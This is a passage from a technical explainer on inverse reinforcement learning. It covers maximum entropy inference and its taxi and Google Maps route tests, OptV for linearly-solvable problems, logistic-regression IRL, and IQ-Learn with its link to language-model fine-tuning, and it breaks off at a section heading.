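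Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, each with 22 features. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the route of each remaining trip from its origin and destination. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The model's route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, while the fastest route did so on 43%.

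### Random outcomes

The 2008 algorithm treats random dynamics only approximately. The soft Bellman equation averages V(s′) over the possible next states, but the algorithm averages exp(V(s′)) and then takes the logarithm. Suppose two roads have the same step reward. One leads to a place worth 0, and the other is equally likely to lead to a place worth 1 or −1. Under the soft Bellman equation, travellers choose each road half the time. Under the 2008 recursion, the uncertain road is worth log((exp(1) + exp(−1))/2) = 0.434, and 61% of travellers choose it. An observer who used this recursion to interpret an even split would wrongly conclude that travellers disliked something about the uncertain road.

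*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) gave a version for information that arrives step by step. Gleave and Toyer explain that the two versions maximise different entropies. The earlier version maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory, which includes the randomness of the dynamics, so it favours actions with uncertain results. The 2010 version maximises causal entropy, which adds up only the entropy of the choices, each given what the decision-maker knew at the time. This leads to the ordinary soft Bellman equation, and so to the economists' model. The two versions agree when the dynamics are deterministic, as on a road network. If there is also no discounting, the recursion is linear in exp(V), and control theorists call such a problem linearly solvable.

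### Feature matching and Bayesian inference

Comparing feature totals predates the use of entropy. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a learner whose expected totals match the expert's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. This is enough for an engineer who wants only good performance, but matching the totals doesn't determine the behaviour. For example, a traveller who goes direct on 42.4% of days, walks home through B on the rest and never takes the bus averages 1.424 crossings, the same as our traveller, who takes the bus on 27% of visits to B.

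Maximum entropy selects the most random of the matching policies. Gleave and Toyer mention a formal defence of this choice: it minimises the expected logarithmic loss if an adversary may pick the true policy from all those consistent with the totals. Their derivation maximises causal entropy while matching the totals, without starting from a reward. The reward weights emerge as the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints.

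Some earlier methods look for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. Ziebart and colleagues object that often no such reward exists, because real behaviour is imperfect and models are incomplete. Maximum margin planning, one of these methods, matched 75.3% of the distance in the taxi test.

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian method keeps a whole distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward, multiplies it by the likelihood of the recorded choices, and draws a long random sequence of rewards from the resulting distribution. An advantage is that rewards the data can't separate all stay in the distribution. But the observer must solve the forward problem again for every draw, and Gleave and Toyer report that researchers had demonstrated the method only in fairly simple environments. Rawat and Rust describe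 a remedy from econometrics, which Imai and colleagues and Norets published in 2009. It updates the action values as the draws proceed, instead of solving for them from scratch each time.

Because the Bayesian method uses the ordinary Bellman values, its predictions also depend on where paths branch. If w were 0, all three paths home would have equal rewards, and maximum entropy would give each a third of the journeys. The Bayesian likelihood would instead give half to the direct road and a quarter to each of the two paths that separate later, at B. Because of this flaw, a model with this likelihood matched 77.3% of the distance on the Pittsburgh data, 1.5 percentage points less than the maximum entropy model.

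### The arithmetic of the inner loop

The simplest way to solve the forward problem is to apply the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly. Each sweep considers every action in every state and every state that might follow. This takes about |A| × |S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states, or ten million for 10 actions and 1,000 states. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so a far-sighted decision-maker, whose γ is closer to 1, takes more computation to model than a short-sighted one. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its original size can take about 460 sweeps when γ is 0.99, and about 46,000 when γ is 0.9999.

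Policy iteration avoids most of this dependence on γ. It computes a candidate policy's values exactly by solving |S| linear equations, improves the policy and repeats, usually for only a few rounds. But solving the equations takes on the order of |S|³ operations, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by eight. With 1,000 states, that is a billion operations, as much work as a hundred sweeps. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, and a grid with ten points for each of six continuous variables has a million states. These figures are for one trial reward, and the outer loop may need to try hundreds.

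Sweeps are easier on road networks because each turn leads to a single next segment, so a sweep takes about one operation per turn, or 900,000 in Pittsburgh. But each destination is a separate forward problem, and information about the destination spreads only one segment per sweep, so a destination 300 segments away doesn't affect a driver's predicted choice until the 300th sweep.

Without a discount, the inner loop may have no solution. Suppose a driver can return to the same spot by either of two loops, each with a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to go round n times, each with weight exp(−0.5n), so the total weight of n rounds is about 1.21ⁿ and the sum over all n is infinite. The model then predicts that the driver never arrives. If each loop has a reward of −1 instead, the sum converges. A search can cross this boundary while adjusting the reward weights.

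The worst case is when the learner doesn't know the dynamics and has to solve the forward problem by trial and error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some tasks a standard inverse method needs on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to get within half the best possible value, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. With two actions and thirty steps, that is about a billion interactions. They find it odd to reduce imitation, which is fairly easy, to repeatedly solving such a hard problem.

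### Cheaper inner loops

Estimating the predicted totals from sampled trajectories takes less computation than calculating them exactly. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, does this for robots with continuous movements and uses a neural network as the reward. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the method improves the policy for only a few rounds between changes to the reward, and uses importance weights to correct for the policy being out of date. If the current policy takes the direct road on half its journeys when the current reward implies a third, each of those journeys counts as two-thirds of a journey. The resulting gradient is less reliable, because weights can't correct for paths that the policy never samples, and part of the gap between observed and predicted totals may come from the unfinished policy rather than the reward. Adversarial methods similarly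 alternate between reward and policy, but train a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, try to make each sample more informative. Their algorithm runs an optimal-control solver on the current reward and uses the resulting trajectory as its next example of what the expert did not do. It accepts a change to the reward weights only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration. In three simulated tasks, in which a point must reach a target while avoiding obstacles, it finished after six, two and two iterations, keeping only the latest trajectory. The two comparison methods each started from twenty trajectories. The tests favoured the approach because the same kind of solver had produced the demonstrations from a reward with the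 same features.

The observer can also avoid the global forward problem by considering only small departures from what the expert did. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function of the actions. Writing g for its gradient there and H for its matrix of second derivatives, the log-likelihood of the demonstration becomes, up to a constant,

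½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H|

At a peak H is negative, so the first term penalises rewards under which the expert could easily have done better by changing the path slightly. The second term favours rewards that make the peak steep. If the dynamics are also linearised, computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the path. The method ignores what a completely different path would have earned. This loses information if the expert chose well among all the paths, but it helps if the expert did not, as in Levine and Koltun's example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route.

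Swamy and colleagues keep the global problem but use the demonstrations to make it easier. Much of the difficulty of learning by trial and error is finding the good states. The demonstrations already contain them, so the learner starts from states the expert visited. In one version, it learns the last step first and works backwards, so the number of interactions per iteration grows with T³ instead of exponentially.

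The disadvantage is that a learner that makes a mistake early can end up somewhere the expert never went, where it has had no practice. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, as in behaviour cloning, whereas standard inverse methods keep it proportional to the number of steps. Swamy and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of start. On simulated walking robots, an even mixture worked better than starting only from expert states, but in mazes, where finding the way is the main difficulty, starting only from expert states worked best. Their mixed method learned faster than the standard one in four of five environments. The mixed method requires a simulator that can place the learner in any chosen state, which is seldom possible in the real world.

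Potential shaping may also reduce computation, because some of the rewards that produce a given policy need much less planning than others, and the log-policy reward needs none. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne and colleagues, 2023) derives a potential that should reduce the planning required. This potential is the average of a state's optimal value and the value of the best action there for someone who acts at random afterwards. In a five-by-five grid, a standard learning algorithm found the best policy sooner with the shaped reward than with the original one. The algorithm never found that policy with a reward from maximum entropy inference, even though that reward encodes the same optimal policy.

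This doesn't yet reduce the computation needed for inference, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. The potential contains the optimal values, which the inner loop has to find. They hope a future algorithm could use its current estimates to improve the potential as it runs.

The largest recent speedup that Rawat and Rust report comes from econometrics. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrite the Bellman equation in a dual form that lets them estimate the reward without solving for an inner fixed point, and they report that this is up to a thousand times faster. Their method also allows the reward to be a neural network.

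### A shorter horizon, tested on Google Maps

Perhaps the most obvious way to reduce the computation is to plan less far ahead. If the observer ignores everything beyond some number of steps, a distant destination has no influence. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) instead use soft planning for the first H steps and assume that the traveller takes the single best path after that. An ordinary shortest-path search finds that path with little computation, so H controls how much of the more demanding soft planning the method does.

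Several older methods are special cases with a particular value of H. With H = 0, the traveller at the junction always takes the best path, as in maximum margin planning. With H = 1, the first choice is probabilistic, but B is valued only by its best continuation, which gives the Bayesian likelihood. With no limit on H, the method is maximum entropy inference. The last column below shows the share of car trips in nine test cities for which the predicted route exactly matched the driver's. All the results use the same kind of reward model.

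| Soft steps H | Equivalent method | "Via B" at the junction | Car routes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning | 100% | 46.8% |
| 1 | Bayesian likelihood | 73% | 49.9% |
| 10 | None | 79% | 50.3% |
| No limit | Maximum entropy | 79% | 50.1% |

Planning with ten soft steps gave the best accuracy and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy, so on these data planning further took longer without improving accuracy. An average car trip covered about a hundred road segments. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may themselves compare all the paths nearby and simplify what lies beyond. The evidence for that is thin, since the advantage over maximum entropy is 0.2 percentage points, and sampling error alone would produce a gap as large about one time in twenty. The faster training is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

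The full study used a network of 200 million states and 110 million training trips from two weeks of navigation. Barnes and colleagues inferred rewards rather than policies or values because the same rewards apply to every destination. A table of policies would need an entry for each of the 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs of place and destination. With rewards, the company can compute a number for each road segment in advance and answer a request with a fast search.

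To make the computation feasible, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged segments that offered no choice and split up the junctions with the most exits, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. Starting the soft values from the best path's reward, instead of from nothing, cut maximum entropy's training time by 16%. Some standard shortcuts failed. For example, a library routine for eigenvectors can in principle replace the backward pass, but exp(V) shrinks exponentially with distance from the destination, and far away the routine's rounding errors were much larger than exp(V) itself. Even so, the final training run took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over many machines.

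The share of routes matched exactly rose by a relative 16% for cars worldwide and 24% for two-wheelers in the test cities, compared with using travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. For cars, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Little of this gain came from the choice of inverse method. In the test cities, a simple linear reward with the new method matched 45.5% of car routes, and the richest reward matched 50.3%. That 4.8-point difference is more than twenty times the gap between the new method and maximum entropy.

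Most of the 360 million parameters in the richest model are separate adjustments for individual road segments, and some of the largest don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment.

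## Can state values be inferred without planning?

Maximum entropy inference and similar methods infer the reward. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) infer the value of each state instead. Their fastest algorithm estimates these values directly from recorded moves, then computes the costs from a formula, without solving the forward problem. Control engineers had long computed costs from values without any data, by designing a value function by hand and working out the cost for which it was optimal.

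The algorithm applies to linearly-solvable decision problems, a restricted class that Todorov introduced in 2007. The formulas for this class use costs instead of rewards, so v(x) is the expected total cost from state x onwards and corresponds to −V.

### Paying to change the odds

A linearly-solvable problem has no list of actions. Each state x has a cost q(x) and passive dynamics p(x′|x), which are the probabilities of moving to each next state if the decision-maker does nothing. The decision-maker can replace these with any other probabilities π(x′|x), as long as nothing impossible becomes possible, and pays a control cost for doing so. This cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

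KL(π‖p) = sum over x′ of π(x′|x) log [π(x′|x) / p(x′|x)]

The cost is zero if the decision-maker leaves the odds unchanged. The cost of making an outcome certain is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it would otherwise happen half the time, and log 100 ≈ 4.6 if it would otherwise happen one time in a hundred.

*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes the key restriction as making noise and control interchangeable, so that anything control can achieve could also have happened by chance. A motorised pendulum fits this description if random jolts act on it in the same way as the motor. Over a short time h, a motor signal u shifts the average next velocity by hu, while the jolts give it a variance of hσ². The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, or hu²/(2σ²). This divergence is the control cost,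 so the cost is the squared effort that engineers often use, except that it falls as the noise increases.

To find the best probabilities, write z(x) = exp(−v(x)), the desirability of a state, and let G(x) be its average under the passive dynamics:

G(x) = sum over x′ of p(x′|x) z(x′)

Without a discount, the Bellman equation is

v(x) = q(x) + the minimum over π of [sum over x′ of π(x′|x) (log [π(x′|x) / p(x′|x)] + v(x′))]

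Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the expression in square brackets equals KL(π ‖ pz/G) − log G(x). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore

π(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x)

which leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), or

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × [sum over x′ of p(x′|x) z(x′)]

This equation is linear in z, so linear algebra solves the forward problem. In a test where a car had to climb a hill, Dvijotham and Todorov found an equally good control law ten times faster than with policy iteration and a hundred times faster than with repeated sweeps of the ordinary Bellman equation.

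The 2008 maximum entropy algorithm also averages exp(V) over random outcomes, so it overvalues roads with uncertain outcomes. The same average is correct in a linearly solvable problem, because the decision-maker can make the better outcome more likely by incurring a cost.

### From arrivals to values

Suppose tourists wander between two squares, A and B, until they reach their hotel. A tourist who just drifted would go from either square to the hotel half the time and to the other square half the time. Of 100 observed departures from A, 80 are to the hotel and 20 are to B. Of 60 observed departures from B, 40 are to the hotel and 20 are to A.

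The tourists pay q(A) whatever they do next, so it plays no part in the choice they make at A. The observer knows the control cost by assumption. That leaves only the values of the two destinations. The hotel has v = 0 and z = 1, and the two moves are equally likely under drift, so z(B) = 20/80 = 0.25 and v(B) = 1.386. In the same way, the choices at B give z(A) = 20/40 = 0.5 and v(A) = 0.693. The costs follow from q(x) = v(x) + log G(x):

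q(A) = 0.693 + log(0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.223

q(B) = 1.386 + log(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.099

So B is the more unpleasant square. The observer had to look only one move ahead, because the tourists' choices already reflect their planning.

Dvijotham and Todorov call the general method OptV. It looks for the values that make the recorded moves most likely. Let a(x′) be the number of recorded arrivals at x′ and b(x) the number of departures from x. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood is

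L(v) = [sum over x′ of a(x′) v(x′)] + [sum over x of b(x) log (sum over x′ of p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)))]

The first term is linear in v and the second is a positive sum of log-sum-exp functions, so L is convex in v and an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. L isn't convex in z, and searching over z was slower and ran into local minima. L depends only on how often each state appears as a departure and as an arrival, so the observer needn't know which departure led to which arrival.

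The derivative of L with respect to v(y) is the number of recorded arrivals at y minus the number predicted. With all values at zero, the model predicts 50 arrivals at B, but the record has only 20, so v(B) must rise. Maximum entropy inference also compares observed with predicted totals, but it has to simulate whole journeys to predict them, while OptV predicts one step ahead from each place where the decision-maker was.

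The same search works with a discount γ. The policy becomes p(x′|x) exp(−γv(x′)), normalised, and the cost becomes

q(x) = v(x) + log [sum over x′ of p(x′|x) exp(−γv(x′))]

With discounting, the Bellman equation is no longer linear in z, which is why the 2012 chapter leaves out discounted problems. However, OptV requires only a policy formula that doesn't contain q, not a linear Bellman equation.

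### Searching over costs instead

To compare the two approaches, Dvijotham and Todorov also built OptQ, which searches for q directly. For each trial q, it solves the linear equation for z, computes the likelihood of the record and adjusts q. This search is convex too. OptQ finds the same answer as OptV if every state has its own value and cost, but it has to solve the forward problem at every step.

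OptQ turns out to include maximum entropy inference. Substituting G(x) = z(x) exp(q(x)) into the policy gives

π(x′|x) = p(x′|x) exp(−q(x)) z(x′) / z(x)

When these probabilities are multiplied along a path, each z in the middle appears once above and once below the line and cancels. The probability of the whole path is its passive probability times exp(−total state cost), divided by z at the start. Maximum entropy inference uses the same expression without the passive probability, so it amounts to OptQ with uniform passive dynamics. (If x has k equally likely next states, the two methods' costs for x differ by log k, because the passive dynamics contribute a factor of 1/k.)

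Dvijotham and Todorov consider the assumption of uniform dynamics especially limiting for physical systems. A pendulum swings under gravity, and a good controller uses that swing instead of using effort to overcome it. An observer who assumed uniform dynamics would attribute motion caused by gravity to the controller's preferences.

### The grid and the pendulum

The first test was an ordinary decision problem, a grid with obstacles. Each action moved the agent to the intended neighbouring cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one of the other neighbours. Dvijotham and Todorov converted the grid problem to a linearly-solvable one by choosing passive dynamics that give each original action the same cost in both problems. The conversion requires that the observer know the cost of each action and that each state have equal numbers of actions and possible next states. The converted problem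 may not have the same solution as the original.

OptV was faster than three earlier inverse methods at every grid size. Maximum entropy inference gave the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. The inferred value function was very similar to the true one. The inferred policy's cost was 6% higher than the optimal policy's on the size-9 grid and 0.3% higher on the size-40 grid. Two of the earlier methods, one by Abbeel and Ng and a linear-programming method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, recovered the optimal policy exactly, but not the costs.

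The grid test provides little evidence about performance with scarce data, because every method received the exact visit frequencies that an infinitely long record would give. It also provides little evidence about long horizons. Dvijotham and Todorov used a discount of 0.5, so a cost ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size, and errors from the conversion can't build up much. This may partly explain the improvement on larger grids, since a policy loses little in cells that are many steps from any high-cost cell. However, the short horizon probably understates OptV's speed advantage. At this discount, seven sweeps reduce the error to a hundredth, so the rival methods had an unusually easy forward problem to solve.

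In the second test, a controller had to bring a pendulum to the upright position at low speed. The states formed a 70 by 70 grid of positions and velocities. The policy from OptV matched the optimal one to within one part in a billion. Its average cost was 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for the method of Syed and colleagues. OptV was also orders of magnitude faster.

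This test favoured OptV. The pendulum problem was linearly solvable by construction, and the methods again received exact probabilities instead of a sample. To limit running time, the rival methods also had to choose from a fixed set of motor signals, 70 for Syed and colleagues' method and only ten for Abbeel and Ng's. The threefold and fourfold differences in cost therefore show OptV's advantage when its assumptions hold exactly, and the results could differ on a pendulum with a different control cost.

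In the third test, the pendulum had to act as a metronome, moving at a constant speed in either direction, and the observer had a finite sample of 12,000 transitions. OptV with a separate value for each state did quite poorly. On a grid as fine as the previous one, 12,000 transitions come to fewer than three per state, and the method does not link the value of one state to that of its neighbour.

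A variant called OptVA deals with this by representing the value function as a sum of a few smooth bumps with adjustable heights, positions and shapes. It places the first bumps where the data are densest, since a good controller spends most of its time in good states. Finding the heights is a convex problem when the positions and shapes are fixed, but optimizing the positions and shapes is not, so a good result depends on where the bumps start. With ten bumps in their initial positions, the estimate only vaguely resembled the true value function, but after adjustment it matched quite accurately. In this version, computing G(x) required a fine grid around the expected next state, which isn't feasible in high dimensions. Dvijotham and Todorov suggested approximation formulas for that case but didn't test them.

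### What makes the answer unique

Dvijotham and Todorov present it as an advantage of their framework that the policy determines both the values and the costs. As Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, point out, an entropy bonus alone doesn't achieve this. The uniqueness comes from the other assumptions. If each move has a certain result, the decision-maker is soft-optimal with the reward

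r(x, move to x′) = −q(x) + log p(x′|x)

An observer who assumes p therefore also assumes how much the decision-maker prefers one move from x over another, apart from what comes after each move. With n states and k moves in each, this assumption reduces the unknowns from nk rewards to n costs.

Even then, the recorded choices have to connect the states, because a choice at x compares only the states within reach of x. Cao and colleagues' linking condition for rewards that depend only on the state also applies here. The grid satisfies it, because each cell offers a choice between neighbours, some of which are also neighbours of the next cell.

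If the observer doesn't know p, the solution is not unique. Any behaviour fits a decision-maker who has no state costs and drifts with passive dynamics equal to the observed frequencies. Substituting these into the formula above gives r = log π, the log-policy reward. Smaller errors about drift also change what the observer infers. The table shows the inferences about the two squares from the same record under different assumptions about drift.

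| Assumed drift to the hotel | v(A) | v(B) | q(A) | q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from A, 50% from B (true) | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.223 | 1.099 |
| 70% from A, 50% from B | 0.693 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 0.251 |
| 80% from A, 67% from B (as observed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the observer thinks tourists leave A for the hotel mostly out of habit. Their avoidance of B therefore needs less explanation, and A now looks more unpleasant than B. All three rows fit the record perfectly.

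How serious this is depends on the system. An engineer can measure a pendulum's passive dynamics by switching off the motor, but there is no equivalent measurement for a tourist, or for the animals in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses the same model. The scale of the costs is also an assumption, like the noise scale σ. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) writes the cost scale as a weight α that multiplies q.

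### Features for costs and for values

Large problems need features because no record of behaviour covers every state. Dvijotham and Todorov concede that good features are generally easier to design for costs than for values. For walking, they suggest a cost based on keeping the centre of mass a certain distance above the ground and moving it towards the goal at a certain speed, with little use of energy. The value of a posture in mid-stride is harder to write down, because it depends on whether the walker is about to fall and what it would take to recover.

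They reply that a method that searches over costs also needs value features. It has to solve the forward problem, and in a large state space it can do so only approximately, by representing the values or the policy with features. The designer then has to choose two sets of features instead of one.

The reply is right about walking robots, but it doesn't apply where an algorithm can solve the forward problem exactly. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, needed no value features for the Pittsburgh road network. On roads, OptV would also have to learn a separate value function for each destination, often from only a few trips, while a search over costs can combine all the trips.

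In a search over costs, value features affect only how well the algorithm approximates the forward problem, and more computation or simulated experience can improve them. In OptV, the value features are the model itself, and the recorded behaviour is the only evidence about them. If they are too coarse, the resulting error in v carries over into the costs. An error of up to ε in v can become 2ε in v + log G. In a continuous problem, v + log G is the cost of a single time step, so with steps of 0.1 the error in the cost per unit of time can be 20ε.

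Dvijotham and Todorov suggest a compromise for observers who want to express the cost in terms of simple features. The observer first infers the values, using features suited to values, then computes the costs from them and fits the simple features to those costs by linear regression. This keeps the amount of computation small, but it still relies on having good value features.

### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

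OptV needs a formula for p and a sum over all possible next states, which rules out problems where a state is, say, a screenful of pixels. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, replaces both with a second set of recorded moves. Taking the logarithm of the policy and using the Bellman equation to eliminate G gives

log [π(x′|x) / p(x′|x)] = v(x) − q(x) − γv(x′)

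For the move from A to B, both sides equal −0.916. A classifier can learn the left side. Suppose one dataset contains the expert's moves and another contains an equal number of baseline moves from the same states. The log-odds that a given move came from the expert then equal the left side. Uchibe trains one neural network for v and another for q to jointly distinguish expert moves from baseline moves. If the two datasets contain different states, a third network corrects for the difference. The method infers costs and values together without solving the forward problem.

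Uchibe tested it on the board game Reversi with 100,000 moves in each dataset. Inference took 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for a maximum entropy method with a neural network that solved the forward problem repeatedly. Players that learned from the two inferred rewards did about equally well. A third method, which estimated the maximum entropy method's predictions from sampled games, took 1.7 hours, but players that learned from its reward were slightly weaker.

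On six Atari video games, Uchibe used the inferred values as a new player's starting values. The expert data were 1.5 million frames of human play. For the baseline data, the game returned to each recorded state and continued with a random action, which requires a simulator that can restore recorded states. In all six games, the player that started with the inferred values and learned from the game's own score performed best. Players that learned from the inferred reward ended up worse than those that learned from the score, as one might expect with imperfect human experts. Starting from inferred values is essentially equivalent to potential shaping with those values as potentials, so it speeds up learning without changing the goal.

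Uchibe names one major limitation, that the results depend heavily on the baseline, and the formulas show why. Suppose the baseline moves come from a second decision-maker with the same passive dynamics but different costs. Dividing one policy by the other cancels p, and the method returns the difference between the two decision-makers' costs, so any cost they share disappears. This can be useful for comparing two people's preferences without knowing their passive dynamics. But an observer who wants the expert's own costs needs a baseline with no preferences between states.

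Uchibe proposed generating the baseline by reinforcement learning on the estimated reward, so that the baseline and the reward estimate would improve together. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2021) later combined forward and inverse learning in a single algorithm, but this reintroduced the forward problem.

### Choosing actions instead of outcomes

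Most decision-makers can't set the probabilities of the next state directly. They can only choose an action, which determines those probabilities. *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems* (Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to this case. The probability of an action depends on known terms and on the expected value of the next state, which the observer calculates using dynamics estimated beforehand. This expected value is linear in v, so maximising the likelihood is still a convex problem, and the observer still doesn't have to solve the forward problem. As in OptV, the cost of the present state doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same for every action.

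Garrabe and colleagues inferred a cost from four runs of a small wheeled robot, and the robot used that cost to reach its destination from new starting points. They also compared their method with two versions of maximum entropy inference on about 300 recorded moves of a simulated pendulum. Their method recovered the cost more accurately and took 40 seconds on average, while the others took 25 and 28 minutes. However, the controller that produced the data planned only one step ahead. For such a controller, the value of the next state is its cost, so the test did not involve the long-range planning that makes values differ from costs. The other two methods assumed a decision-maker who plans far ahead, which put them at a disadvantage on these data in both accuracy and speed.

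## Can action values be inferred without a separate reward?

An observer can infer action values, up to an unknown constant for each state, without a model of the dynamics. A behaviour-cloning network usually gives each action a score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, just as a soft-optimal policy does with action values. Once the network matches the observed behaviour, its logits therefore equal the action values plus that constant. At the junction, the network might output 5 and 3.687 for the two roads at A, and −2 and −3 for the two ways home from B. Subtracting the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits in each state removes the constant and leaves the advantages, such as −0.238 for "via B".

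Behaviour cloning ignores the connections between states. The inverse Bellman step, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], turns any set of action values into rewards. Adding 3 to both logits at B therefore raises both implied rewards at B by 3 and lowers the implied reward for going to B by 3. An observer who expects small rewards can rule out most such additions. A learner can also use the dynamics to work out what to do in a state the expert never visited, if some action there leads back to familiar states.

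*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) illustrated the second benefit with a three-state problem lasting 100 steps. The first move led at random to one of two states, and the single expert recording included only one of them. Behaviour cloning had no data on the other state and averaged 54 points. The paper's own method, inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), could interact with the environment during training and scored the full 100.

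### Replacing the reward with Q

IQ-Learn starts from a game between two players. One chooses a reward r that makes the expert look better than the learner. The other chooses the learner's policy π to earn as much reward and entropy as possible. The score is

L(π, r) = expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward − learner's entropy − ψ(r)

with every term totalled over the journey and discounted. The reward player tries to raise the score and the policy player to lower it. The last term, ψ, is a regulariser, a penalty on rewards that are large or otherwise implausible. Adversarial methods play this game with two networks, and their training is often unstable. Garg and colleagues remove the reward in four steps.

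The first step is to let the reward player choose Q instead of r. For a fixed policy π, let V^π(s) be the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. The inverse Bellman step with this V^π turns each Q into one reward. Each reward also gives one Q, because the equation is then the Bellman equation for evaluating π, which has a single solution when γ is below 1. The player therefore has the same options whether it chooses Q or r.

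Second, they simplify the learner's side of the score. The learner's expected reward plus entropy, totalled from the start, is by definition the value of the starting state. Without the penalty, the score becomes

expert's expected total of [Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)]] − V^π(start)

The third step is to solve for the policy that minimizes the score. With Q fixed, the policy affects the score only through V^π, and a higher V^π in any state can only lower the score. The minimizing policy is therefore always the softmax of Q, which raises V^π(s) to its maximum, the soft value V(s), and can be found without planning.

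Fourth, they substitute that policy and put the penalty back. For a penalty of c times the squared reward, averaged over the expert's steps, the objective is

J(Q) = expert's expected total of φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]) − V(start), where φ(x) = x − cx²

Only Q remains to be found. The log-sum-exp function is convex, so −V is concave, and an increasing concave function of a concave expression is also concave. J therefore has no false peaks where φ is increasing. The squared penalty makes φ decrease beyond x = 1/(2c), so J may have false peaks there, but Garg and colleagues prove that the game still has a single solution. This guarantee applies when Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. If Q is a neural network, J is not generally concave in the network's weights.

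### What the penalty decides

Without the penalty, the method is behaviour cloning. For a journey through B, the expression inside J is

[Q(A, via B) − V(B)] + Q(B, a) − V(A) = [Q(A, via B) − V(A)] + [Q(B, a) − V(B)]

The right-hand side is the log-probability of the traveller's two choices. Kang makes the same point for the general case. The penalty selects one reward from the family.

The table gives the solutions at the junction for two strengths of penalty, assuming unlimited data.

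| Penalty weight c | "Via B" | "Direct" | "Walk" | "Bus" | Share via B | Share walking from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.13 | −0.48 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 79% | 73% |
| 1/4 | 0.09 | −0.34 | 0.27 | −0.40 | 75% | 66% |
| True rewards | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 79% | 73% |

With a very weak penalty, the method reproduces the observed behaviour and, of the rewards that fit it, selects the one with the smallest average square, which is another normalisation. If the council diverted the direct road to B, these rewards would predict a 65% share for "via B" instead of the true 73%. A stronger penalty shrinks the rewards and makes the predicted choices more random than the observed ones.

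At the solution, setting the derivative of the score to zero gives

r(s,a) = (1 − learner's frequency / expert's frequency) / (2c)

where the frequencies count how often each takes action a in state s. With c = 1/4, the learner goes via B on 75.2% of journeys and the expert on 78.8%, which gives 2 × (1 − 0.752/0.788) = 0.09. The inferred reward thus measures the remaining difference between learner and expert.

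Other penalties correspond to other measures of that difference. The squared penalty gives the χ² divergence, a bound on the size of the reward gives the total variation distance, and a limit on how sharply the reward can change gives the Wasserstein distance. Garg and colleagues mostly used the squared penalty because the Wasserstein version was harder to stabilise on complex tasks.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning of a language model is IQ-Learn without a discount or an extra penalty. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) of an example answer, which is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. Under this equivalence, the model's logits serve as action values and its log-probabilities as a shaped reward. Log-probabilities are never positive, so maximising their total would favour short answers.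 Li and colleagues instead reward each token by its log-probability minus the log-probability it gets from a version of the model saved halfway through training. Further training on this reward improved four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following tests, using only the original demonstrations and their prompts.

### The algorithm and its first results

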